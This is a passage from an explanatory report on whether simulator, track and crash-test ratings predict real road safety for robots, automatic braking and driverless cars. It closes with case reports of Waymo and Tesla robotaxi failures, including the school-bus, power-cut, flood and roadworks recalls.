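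Some real-world tests use vehicles smaller than a full-sized car. Aich and colleagues tested their offline scores outside the simulator with a converted remote-control car on a pedestrian plaza, and with a small indoor robot that had to stop for traffic lights and mechanical toys. Weighting errors by uncertainty worked best indoors, but on the plaza a plain average of steering and speed errors predicted the driving score better. These trials involve real cameras and bumpy ground, but the conditions are very different from city traffic.

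### Robots in simulation and in the workshop

Robot arms are safer and cheaper to test than cars, so researchers can more easily test several systems both in simulation and on real hardware. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a simulated copy of a low-cost arm and tested five control systems trained without any real data from his set-up. The five systems ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real arm, but each system's success rate was higher in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points.

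A random ranking of five systems has a 1 in 120 chance of matching their real order, so the simulator results were almost certainly related to real performance. But some of the real differences were small. One system succeeded in 29 of 45 real attempts and another in 24 of 45, a gap that would not be surprising if the two were equally good. Another round of real tests could easily reverse their order.

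Other simulators understate success. In a dish-stacking task from *SimFoundry* (2026), three models succeeded in 100, 100 and 40 percent of real attempts but only 34, 64 and 0 percent of simulated ones. Requiring a 70 percent success rate in simulation would have ruled out two models that never failed at the real task. *X2Real* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success for general tasks, which fell to 0.74 when three tasks requiring precision were included. The robot's model, trained without any simulated data, struggled with those three tasks in the simulator.

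Whether a system scores higher in simulation than in reality probably depends partly on where it was trained. Hickok's systems were trained in the simulator and did better there, while the model in *X2Real* was trained on real data and did better in reality. A pass mark set for one kind of system would then be too lenient or too strict for the other, even in the same simulator.

A simulator that ranks one group of robots correctly may rank the next group wrongly. Hickok cites a re-test of SIMPLER, a simulator known for predicting real rankings. The re-test covered five new systems, three simulators and 1,115 real attempts, and SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the real one. Developers therefore have to repeat the validation when the robots, tasks or cameras change, which reduces the savings from simulation.

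### The two-part assessment at Mcity

Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan have combined fixed scenarios with random traffic in a two-part assessment that an outside body could run without access to a car's software. The first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, checks known skills one at a time, like a driving test for people. The second, the Driving Intelligence Test, puts the car in simulated traffic for whole laps of a route and estimates how often it crashes. Both use a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, which has an urban main road, six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts.

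The first part tests 14 skills in known scenarios, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in, turning left across traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. Liu and colleagues chose them to cover the types of collision that made up 63 percent of crashes in the surrounding county in 2021.

The cut-in test is based on 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic, each described by the gap between the vehicles and their difference in speed. Each combination of gap and speed difference is rated by comparing how hard the car would have to brake with how hard human drivers brake in cut-ins. A case is medium-risk if it requires braking that only 1 to 10 percent of the recorded drivers reached, and high-risk if fewer than 1 percent did. The test leaves out trivial and impossible cases and samples the high-risk ones most densely.

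Each case runs three times. A single collision fails the case, and a single failed case fails the skill. The 14 skills have 783 cases between them, or about 2,350 runs.

In the second part, the other simulated vehicles behave like recorded human drivers, including their occasional mistakes. Liu and colleagues adjusted the frequency of these mistakes until the simulated crashes resembled Michigan's crash records. The simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. This match is reassuring, but it isn't an independent check because they tuned the simulation to fit those records.

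At that rate, a car as safe as a human driver would have one crash in about 333,000 miles, which makes plain simulation very slow. The test therefore re-weights crashes from deliberately dangerous traffic, as explained earlier. This method is called importance sampling, and a short derivation shows why it gives the right answer. Let x be everything the surrounding traffic does during one lap, and let P(x) be its probability in natural traffic. Let A(x) be 1 if the tested car crashes on that lap and 0 if it does not. The crash rate per lap is the sum over all possible laps:

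R = Σ P(x) × A(x)

Now suppose the simulator draws its laps from altered traffic, in which x has probability q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

R = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × A(x)

The right-hand side is an average over laps in the altered traffic, with each crash multiplied by the weight P(x)/q(x). Testers can therefore run n laps in that traffic, add up the weights of the laps that ended in a crash, and divide by n. Since a lap consists of many decisions by other drivers, its weight is the product of the ratios for each decision.

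Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one lap in 10,000, and the tested car crashes in a fifth of these cut-ins and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is 2 in 100,000 laps, so seeing 20 crashes would take about a million laps. If the simulator makes the cut-in happen on one lap in ten, 1,000 laps will contain about 100 cut-ins and 20 crashes. Each crash is then weighted by the cut-in's true frequency divided by its simulated frequency, which is 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. The estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or 2 in 100,000, which matches the true rate using a thousandth of the laps.

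The method is efficient only if the testers can tell in advance which events might cause a crash. Liu and colleagues score each possible manoeuvre by multiplying how often real drivers make it by the chance that it would lead to a crash. At each moment, they alter only the vehicle with the highest total score. Because they treat the tested car's software as unknown, they estimate the chance of a crash from a model of a human driver. The simulation therefore produces more of the situations that would be dangerous for a person. Situations that expose a weakness no human driver shares come up no more often than usual, so finding them takes many more laps.

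Liu and colleagues applied both parts to Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software that many researchers use. It passed on 6 of the 14 skills, including cut-ins, following another car and stopping for a pedestrian at a crossing. Crash rates varied widely among the eight skills it failed. The car hit the pedestrian in 79 percent of runs when there was no marked crossing, but crashed in under 3 percent of left turns across traffic. Although it passed on cut-ins, the car overreacted to 81 percent of them, which could cause a rear-end crash on a real road.

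In the second part, about 3,500 laps gave an estimated crash rate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. That is about 1,000 times the human rate. The true ratio may be lower, because the simulation counts bumps at under 5 mph, many of which would not appear in official crash records. However, these bumps are very unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference.

The laps also revealed a fault that the fixed scenarios had missed. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at one particular position relative to the car, the software planned a new path and then got stuck. A scripted test would have found this only by putting the vehicle in that exact position. The developers fixed the fault after learning of it. Both the laps and the fixed scenarios showed that the car hardly reacted to drivers who pushed into a roundabout when the car had the right of way.

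Autoware did badly in both parts, but results from one system can't show whether software with 10 of the 14 skills would crash less often than software with 6, or how much less. That would require running the same two tests on a range of systems, including some good ones. Even then, the results could agree partly because the tests share errors. Both use simulation, and Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of surrounding objects instead of making it detect them, so the results leave out every mistake its cameras and lidar would have caused.

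The trials on the physical track do not resolve the question either. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving passed all ten cases it attempted, five with a vehicle turning across its path and five with a child dummy crossing the road. Five passes in five attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 percent. Autoware had failed both skills in simulation, but it did not attempt them on the track, and the Tesla was not tested in the simulation. Autoware did drive a real Lincoln around the track among virtual vehicles, again with its perception bypassed. It crashed in several ways that Liu and colleagues describe as consistent with the simulation, but they give no crash rate for those laps. They present the track trials as a demonstration that the method is practical, and the trials do show that.

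### Agreement on rare failures

Two tests can agree on nearly every scene and still disagree on all the dangerous ones. If 10,000 scenes produce ten crashes on the road and none in a simulator, the two tests agree on whether a crash occurs in 99.9 percent of scenes, even though the simulator missed all ten crashes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their method, which estimates average performance and does not cover the worst cases.

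Comparing more systems in the same simulator does little to show whether their scores predict performance on the road. The closed-loop scores in the three comparisons with open-loop tests all came from CARLA or nuPlan. If a simulator leaves out glare from a low sun, no system is tested on it, and the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores can stay high. The correlation may even be higher than it would be with glare, which could affect some systems more than others.

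Developers can check a simulator more directly by reconstructing real crashes and near misses in it, running the same version of the software, and counting how many happen again. Fremont and colleagues did something similar when they re-simulated their track runs. If few failures recurred, that would be strong evidence that passing in simulation gives false confidence. A high count would be encouraging, but only for the kinds of failure that have already happened on a road or a track.

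## Crash records compared with test ratings

Crash records can show directly whether cars that do better in tests also do better on the road. The link is best established for crash protection, or how well a car shields people in a crash. IIHS and Euro NCAP have been crashing cars into barriers since the 1990s, and the early results varied enough for researchers to compare highly rated cars with poorly rated ones.

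### Crash protection

In IIHS's moderate-overlap test, 40 percent of the car's width hits a crushable barrier at 40 mph. The small-overlap test uses a rigid barrier and 25 percent of the width, much as if the front corner had struck a tree. In the side test, a moving barrier about as tall as an SUV runs into the driver's side. IIHS compares deaths in rated cars with deaths in cars rated "poor":

| Test | Deaths counted | Good | Acceptable | Marginal |
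|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap | Drivers in head-on crashes with a similar vehicle | 46% lower | – | – |
| Small overlap | Drivers in all frontal crashes | 12% lower | 11% lower | 5% lower |
| Side (original) | Drivers hit from the left | 70% lower | 64% lower | 49% lower |

The risk falls with each step up in the side rating, as expected if the test measures something that matters. In the small-overlap test, the risk is almost the same for acceptable and good ratings.

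The small-overlap figure comes from IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), which covers crashes from 2012 to 2020. The researchers divided driver deaths by the number of drivers in police-reported frontal crashes, so a model's death rate is not higher just because its owners crash often. They also adjusted for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics.

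The researchers could not identify small-overlap crashes in the federal data, which probably hides much of the effect. When IIHS introduced the test, these crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with a good moderate-overlap rating. If the whole 12 percent reduction came from a quarter of the deaths, the risk in those crashes would have fallen by 48 percent (12 ÷ 25), close to the moderate-overlap figure.

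Frontal ratings can be compared only between cars of similar weight. Each car hits the barrier under its own momentum, so a heavy car has to absorb more energy than a light one to earn the same grade. In a real head-on crash between the two, however, the heavy car has the advantage. If a 2,000 kg car and a 1,000 kg car collide at 40 mph each and stay locked together, the lighter car's speed changes by about 53 mph and the heavier one's by about 27 mph. Side ratings can be compared across weights because the same barrier hits every car at the same speed.

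European research also supports crash ratings. *Developments in car crash safety*, a 2019 conference paper by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, analysed 202,360 two-car crashes reported to the Swedish police, together with hospital records. People in cars with five Euro NCAP stars had a 22 percent lower risk of serious or fatal injury than people in two-star cars. Their risk of death was 40 percent lower, plus or minus 16 percentage points.

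Both cars in a two-car crash are in the same collision, so comparing injuries between them removes differences in crash speed. An analyst can then correct for the cars' weights. Differences between the occupants remain, such as age. An 80-year-old is more likely to die than a 30-year-old in any car.

*An evaluation of the EuroNCAP crash test safety ratings* (2007) compared scores with injuries by body region, such as a car's chest score with chest injuries. It used British crashes from 1996 to 2005, controlled for seat-belt use, the vehicles' weight ratio and crash severity, and found statistically significant relationships. The link seems weaker for minor injuries. According to a review in *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity*, Lie and Tingvall found that cars with different Euro NCAP ratings differed in severe and fatal injuries but not in minor ones.

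Some crash records do not match the test ratings. *Side impact motor vehicle crashes* looked at American adults in rear seats whose side of the car was hit. The share with serious or fatal injuries was 1.9 percent in cars with a good side rating, 8.2 percent in acceptable ones, 3.2 percent in marginal ones and 1.6 percent in poor ones. Only 411 people in the sample were in rated cars, and the shares are not adjusted for age or seat-belt use, so they are not strong evidence that the rating fails to predict injury in the back seat, but they don't show that it succeeds either.

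Euro NCAP also scores how well the front of a car protects a pedestrian it hits. *The correlation between pedestrian injury severity in real life crashes* found that pedestrians hit by medium-scoring cars had a 17 to 38 percent lower risk of permanent impairment than those hit by low-scoring cars, with the largest reduction for the most severe impairment. The study found this reduction in urban areas with speed limits up to 50 km/h, but no significant reduction in faster zones.

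### Automatic braking on the road

Most research on automatic emergency braking (AEB) compares cars that have it with cars that don't. The largest recent American study is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government. The study linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation did the analysis.

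Nobody knows how many miles each of those vehicles drove, so PARTS used a method called quasi-induced exposure. The analyst picks a control crash that AEB should not affect, such as being hit from behind, and uses it as a stand-in for time on the road. The estimated reduction is

1 − (A ÷ B) ÷ (C ÷ D)

where A is the number of times equipped cars ran into the vehicle ahead, B is their number of control crashes, and C and D are the same counts for unequipped cars. If equipped cars have 500 relevant crashes and 1,000 control crashes, while unequipped cars have 1,000 of each, the reduction is 50 percent. PARTS also adjusted for driver age, alcohol, weather, speed limit and other factors.

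Cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 49 percent less often than cars without it. The reduction was 55 percent for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 42 percent for those with serious or fatal ones. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB is not designed to handle. The overall reduction rose from 46 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52 percent for 2021 to 2023. These figures probably understate the effect of AEB when it is switched on, since PARTS knew only whether a car was built with AEB, not whether the driver had left it on.

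The results for pedestrians are much weaker. Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, studied models on which pedestrian AEB was optional, so cars with and without it were otherwise much alike. Cars with the system had 25 to 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes, depending on the method. Cicchino found no evidence of an effect in the dark without street lighting, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning.

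PARTS puts the reduction at only 8.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.6 to 13.2 percent. The two studies count different crashes. PARTS includes cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom a system designed to recognise pedestrians may miss. It also counts only crashes with a reported injury, but this cannot explain the gap, because Cicchino found a slightly larger effect, 29 to 30 percent, when counting only injury crashes. PARTS also covers many more vehicle models, and some of their systems may be worse than the ones Cicchino studied.

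Both figures are far below what a buyer might expect after watching a car stop for the dummy every time. The rating could still identify the better systems, but it does not predict what share of crashes a car will avoid.

### Better-rated against worse-rated braking

Comparing cars with and without automatic emergency braking (AEB) shows that AEB works, but it does not show whether systems with higher test ratings prevent more crashes. That would require comparing the crash rates of cars with high-rated and low-rated AEB, as researchers have done for crash protection ratings. Very few published studies have done this for AEB, so how well its ratings predict real crashes remains largely unmeasured.

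The closest comparisons group cars by feature package or model year rather than by test rating. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the insurance-data affiliate of IIHS, compared feature packages on Mazda cars and found that packages with more advanced features generally went with larger reductions in insurance claims (HLDI, 2025). But a larger package may add lane-keeping, better high beams and rear braking together, so the result is weak evidence about the front braking system alone. The improvement that PARTS found in newer AEB systems is also weak evidence about ratings, because PARTS grouped cars by model year, not test score.

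Headlight ratings are the best example of a crash-avoidance rating that researchers have checked against crash records. IIHS measures how far a car's headlights reach on straights and curves, and how much they dazzle oncoming drivers. It reports that cars with headlights rated good have 19 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes at night than cars with headlights rated poor. The reduction is 15 percent for headlights rated acceptable and 10 percent for those rated marginal.

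The data for a similar study of AEB may already exist. PARTS had 4,173 injury crashes between equipped cars and pedestrians or other people outside vehicles. If these were split roughly evenly between higher-rated and lower-rated systems, and both groups had driven the same distance, chance alone would usually make the two counts differ by no more than about 6 percent, so a true difference of 15 percent should be detectable. The confidence interval would be wider in practice, because the analyst also has to estimate exposure. PARTS's rules against identifying individual companies' data could also prevent it from publishing results by model.

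Indirect evidence on whether AEB works outside its test conditions is mixed. IIHS's original test stopped at 25 mph, but IIHS found that AEB also prevented crashes at higher speeds, although the rating did not show which systems did so. The first pedestrian ratings used only daylight tests. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (IIHS, 2022) reports that, at night on roads without streetlights, cars with and without the system had the same risk of a pedestrian crash. IIHS then added a night test. AEB is also less effective against lorries and motorcycles, which the original vehicle test did not include.

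### Why structure may carry over better

Crash ratings may predict results on the road well because metal under load and brakes both respond predictably when conditions change slightly, while learned perception may not. A passenger compartment that resists a 40 mph impact will probably also resist one at 35 mph. After track tests with different clothing, Kidd and Spivey suggested that detection software may be "too brittle" for night-time variations. Headlights also fit this explanation, because the test measures how far the light reaches, which is much the same on any straight road.

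The crash data do not prove it, however. Studies of crash protection compare better-rated cars with worse-rated ones, while studies of AEB compare cars with and without the system, so their percentages cannot be compared directly. The outcomes also differ, because a crash rating has to predict only what happens once a collision has begun, while AEB's effect also depends on what the driver was doing beforehand and whether the system was on.

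Carmakers strengthened their cars in response to the driver-side small-overlap test, but IIHS found that the improvements did not always extend to the passenger side. Protection in the back seat also lagged while the moderate-overlap test had a dummy only in the driver's seat. Because the same physics applies, a test of one part of a car helps predict how that part will perform in similar impacts, but it is much less useful for predicting how a differently built part will perform.

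### Waymo's crash rates

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to share the credit or the blame, which makes its crash record easier to interpret. Waymo publishes by far the most data. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
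|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The first row represents about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 predicted from the benchmark. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, which is large even at the low end.

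The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against 404 expected, and 7 with pedestrians, against 93 expected. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 against 169 expected. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and a driverless car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) applied the same method to Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. The benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven little, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two to the human count, while a collision between a Waymo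 car and a human driver adds one to Waymo's. Counting each human collision once would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe.

The benchmark for injury crashes also includes a correction, based on the assumption that people do not report 32 percent of them to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles. Waymo's cars would still have fewer injury crashes, but the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82.

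The benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers and old vehicles, and its mileage data cannot be split into day and night driving. A stricter comparison would use sober, attentive people in new cars. Waymo defends the benchmark as a measure of the change from present-day traffic, which is reasonable if the question is whether to allow the service. Waymo also cites a 25-million-mile study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models. The reductions were only slightly larger when the comparison included all cars.

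The best outside check is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

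The results for individual cities were less consistent. IIHS found reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. Part of the gap is probably because IIHS also counted crashes with only property damage. Waymo's adjustment for neighbourhoods may also explain some of it, because it raises the benchmark where Waymo drives mainly in the riskier parts of a city.

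IIHS mainly criticizes the federal reporting system, which requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Its researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but without mileage data they could not calculate a crash rate for either company. Waymo's good record therefore provides no evidence about its competitors' safety. It also provides little evidence about deaths, since Waymo states that it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes.

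### A score to compare with the record

Checking whether testing predicted this record would require a test score from before the cars went into service. Waymo relies on an internal safety case and approval process, which produces no public score that outsiders can compare with other companies' scores.

Two studies partly substitute for a direct comparison of test ratings with crash records. Schnelle and colleagues put Waymo's car through some of the hardest Euro NCAP and NHTSA track tests, and it avoided a collision in every run, which would have earned the highest rating. That result is consistent with a low crash rate, but many production cars also earn top marks for automatic emergency braking, and nobody would expect them to drive safely without a person. The second study simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of them when it replaced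 the driver who started the crash, and Waymo reports that it avoided 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's record of serious crashes agrees with these results, but it combines different crashes, cities and versions of the software.

Even an excellent match between a test rating and a crash record would be a single data point. If three companies had taken the same test before launch and published their crashes and miles afterwards, one could check whether the company with the best score also had the lowest crash rate. With three companies, that would happen by chance a third of the time.

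### When every car passes

If every model has the same score, there is no correlation with crash rates to calculate. When a little spread is left, the correlation shrinks. If r is the correlation across all cars and u is the spread of scores in the remaining group as a fraction of the original spread, the correlation in that group is about

r·u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter throughout, a strong correlation of 0.7 falls to 0.19 when the spread of test ratings shrinks to a fifth. A researcher who studied only the newer cars, whose ratings vary less, could wrongly conclude that the test had never been useful.

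Successful tests tend to reach a point where nearly every car does well. In 1995, IIHS rated the geometry of 3 percent of head restraints good and 82 percent poor. Later, nearly all were good. Researchers could measure that good restraints led to 24 percent fewer neck injuries than poor ones because so many cars with poor restraints were still on the road. IIHS dropped its roof-strength, head-restraint and original automatic emergency braking (AEB) tests after almost every car had reached the top grades. A harder AEB test produced a wider range of ratings in 2024, but IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* reports that 22 of 30 vehicles were already good or acceptable a year later. Researchers can best compare those ratings with crashes by following the early cars while their ratings still differ.

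Studies of whether a feature works at all have the same problem. By model year 2020, few new cars lacked AEB, and new cars tend to crash less for other reasons. PARTS therefore had to subtract an adjustment from its estimates for those years to avoid crediting AEB with the whole difference in crash rates.

### Who buys the safer car

People who choose a highly rated car may drive differently from people who do not. Suppose two models are equally safe, and that drivers under 25 have 10 crashes a year per 1,000 cars while older drivers have 4. If 30 percent of the first model's drivers are under 25 and 10 percent of the second's are, the first has 5.8 crashes per 1,000 cars and the second has 4.6, so the second looks 21 percent safer. Comparing drivers of the same age removes this difference, but researchers cannot adjust for caution in the same way because police reports do not record it.

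Quasi-induced exposure corrects for how much people drive, but not for how cautiously they drive. A driver who keeps a long following distance will hit others less often but may be hit from behind just as often. If such drivers are more likely to pay for AEB, its estimated benefit will include some of the effect of their caution.

Cars with and without an automated system can also differ in other equipment. In a study of partial automation on the Nissan Rogue, Cicchino found that the difference in crash rates between cars with and without the system was greatest in the dark. IIHS explains that the equipped cars were more likely to have better headlights, which could account for part of the difference.

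### Software that changes after the test

A car's steel frame changes little after the crash test, but its software may be updated. If it is, the car's crash record covers both versions of the software, although the test rated only the earlier one.

Waymo's figures combine every release since its driverless service began. Its fleet now covers about 50 million miles a quarter. If a new release doubled the injury crash rate over the most recent 50 million miles, from 0.67 to 1.34 per million, the rate over all 271 million miles would rise only to about 0.79. The published reduction would fall from 82 to 79 percent.

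Publishing crashes and miles for each release would reveal a doubling of injury crashes, since a quarter would have about 67 instead of the usual 34. It would not reveal a doubling of crashes that cause serious injury or death, because at Waymo's present rate a quarter has one or none, and with a release twice as dangerous it would usually have one or two.

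## Case reports of failures after deployment

Reports on individual driverless car failures often give the cause, which crash rates do not, and they also cover failures that end without a crash. Useful questions about each case are what testing came first, whether the situation was new or merely untested, whether a reasonable test would have caught the fault, and whether the repair worked.

Most of the cases below involve Waymo, but that doesn't mean it is the least safe company. It has by far the most driverless miles, and its recall filings give dates and causes, so outsiders can study its faults more easily than its competitors'. Waymo did most of the testing that preceded these failures, and little of it is public.

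### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the school bus's way and moved the car to clear the path. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident was on 22 September.

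A stopped school bus is a common sight inside the operational design domain (ODD), and a suitable test is easy to describe. Testers park a bus with its stop arm out, let the car stop, and wait until the arm goes back in. The fault appeared only after the car had slowed or stopped, so a test that ended when the car halted would have recorded a pass. Too few runs could also miss the fault. If the car drove off early at one stop in fifty, it would have a 55 percent chance of completing thirty runs without doing so. Tests that checked only for collisions would have missed the problem, since Waymo knew of no collisions from it.

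Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. After "successful validation", according to its filing, the company updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. Austin ISD, the city's school district, then counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. In one of the five, a car passed a school bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it. Some of these cars may not yet have been updated. But Education Week (2026) reports that violations continued after the December recall, and the district had documented 23 by late January.

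In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours of tests with two cars. A district official told School Transportation News, a trade magazine, that two or three more violations followed.

At least one of the later failures had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an incident on the morning of 12 January. The car correctly stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

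The November repair may have worked as intended in this case. A remote assistant made the mistake, and the system allowed one wrong answer to send the car past the bus. Parking-lot tests would not reveal that weakness unless they included the remote assistants, working at their usual pace with the usual camera images.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair in November 2026. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. Waymo responds that it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

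That is fairly good evidence of improvement. If schools were open for about twenty weeks of that period, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.15 citations a week, compared with the 1.5 violations a week that Austin ISD counted in autumn 2025. The comparison assumes that every violation leads to a citation, which is doubtful.

### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before they go. A backlog of these requests built up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

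Waymo told California's regulator in a filing that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. It did not say how many had stalled, and still had not three weeks later, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

A small rise in demand can cause long delays once staff are fully occupied. In a hypothetical example, the remote team can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, most cars get a quick answer. At 25, the backlog grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 requests are unanswered and a car that sends a new one waits 15 minutes.

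Waymo writes that its procedure for dark traffic signals had worked in smaller outages. The new condition was the number of cars that needed help at once. A car tested alone at a dark junction would probably have passed, and repeating the test a thousand times would not have revealed the problem, because cars in separate runs don't compete for the same assistants. Simulating hundreds of cars at dark junctions, with a realistic number of assistants to answer their requests, would probably have revealed it.

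Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended service earlier. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. A Waymo manager explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company has since arranged to alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars need not request confirmation at each dark signal. This should prevent the backlog, but it also removes a human check. The 7,000 crossings are only partial evidence that the cars can do without that check, since assistants had confirmed some of them.

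The overload also affected emergency crews. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo took longer to answer its hotline for first responders. City officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on those crews to move its disabled cars.

### Floods and roadworks in 2026

Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Two recalls that year concerned hazards common in many of those cities.

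On 20 April, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Its software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but the car slowed without stopping. Floodwater then swept it into a creek, as Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 cars and systems dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for years. Another car had become stranded in San Antonio earlier in April, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026), but the filing's chronology starts with the later incident.

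The sensors worked on 20 April, but the car responded wrongly. Testers could have checked that response in simulation, without any water, by marking the lane ahead as impassable and seeing whether the car stopped from each speed it was allowed to drive at.

Waymo's interim repair, made the same day, was to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This enforced ODD depends on knowing where the floods will be. On 20 May, a storm flooded parts of Atlanta before any flash flood advisory went out. A videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution was in a Waymo car that got stuck three times, once after driving into a flooded road at normal speed, and staff had to reverse it out twice (AJC, 2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November several cars got stuck on flooded streets in San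 Francisco and caused traffic jams.

The other recall involved freeway roadworks. In six incidents in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to it. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo updated the fleet's software in June.

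Planned roadworks and traffic cones are common, and testers can set them up cheaply on a track. The seven incidents in one day also show why failures in a fleet are not independent. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but every car with the same software is likely to make the same mistake.

California regulators barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 17 November after a series of safety incidents, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). The regulators evidently still had concerns about freeway driving after the June update, though these may not be limited to roadworks.

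### Plastic posts in Austin

A passenger in Austin filmed a Tesla Robotaxi at a kerb extension marked off by plastic posts. The car crept forward, backed up, crept forward again, then drove through the posts and continued its journey. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* (August 2026) also reports that Tesla's head of AI had recently told investors that the service had had "zero notable incidents".

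The posts were a visible part of the street, so this was not a very new condition. A test drive along the same route could have included them, but a fixed course without a kerb extension could not. The video does not show why the car drove on. Its software may have missed the posts, or it may have detected them and treated them as safe to push aside. These faults would need different repairs, and treating an object as safe to push aside could be reasonable if it were a plastic bag.

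### Crashes in ordinary conditions

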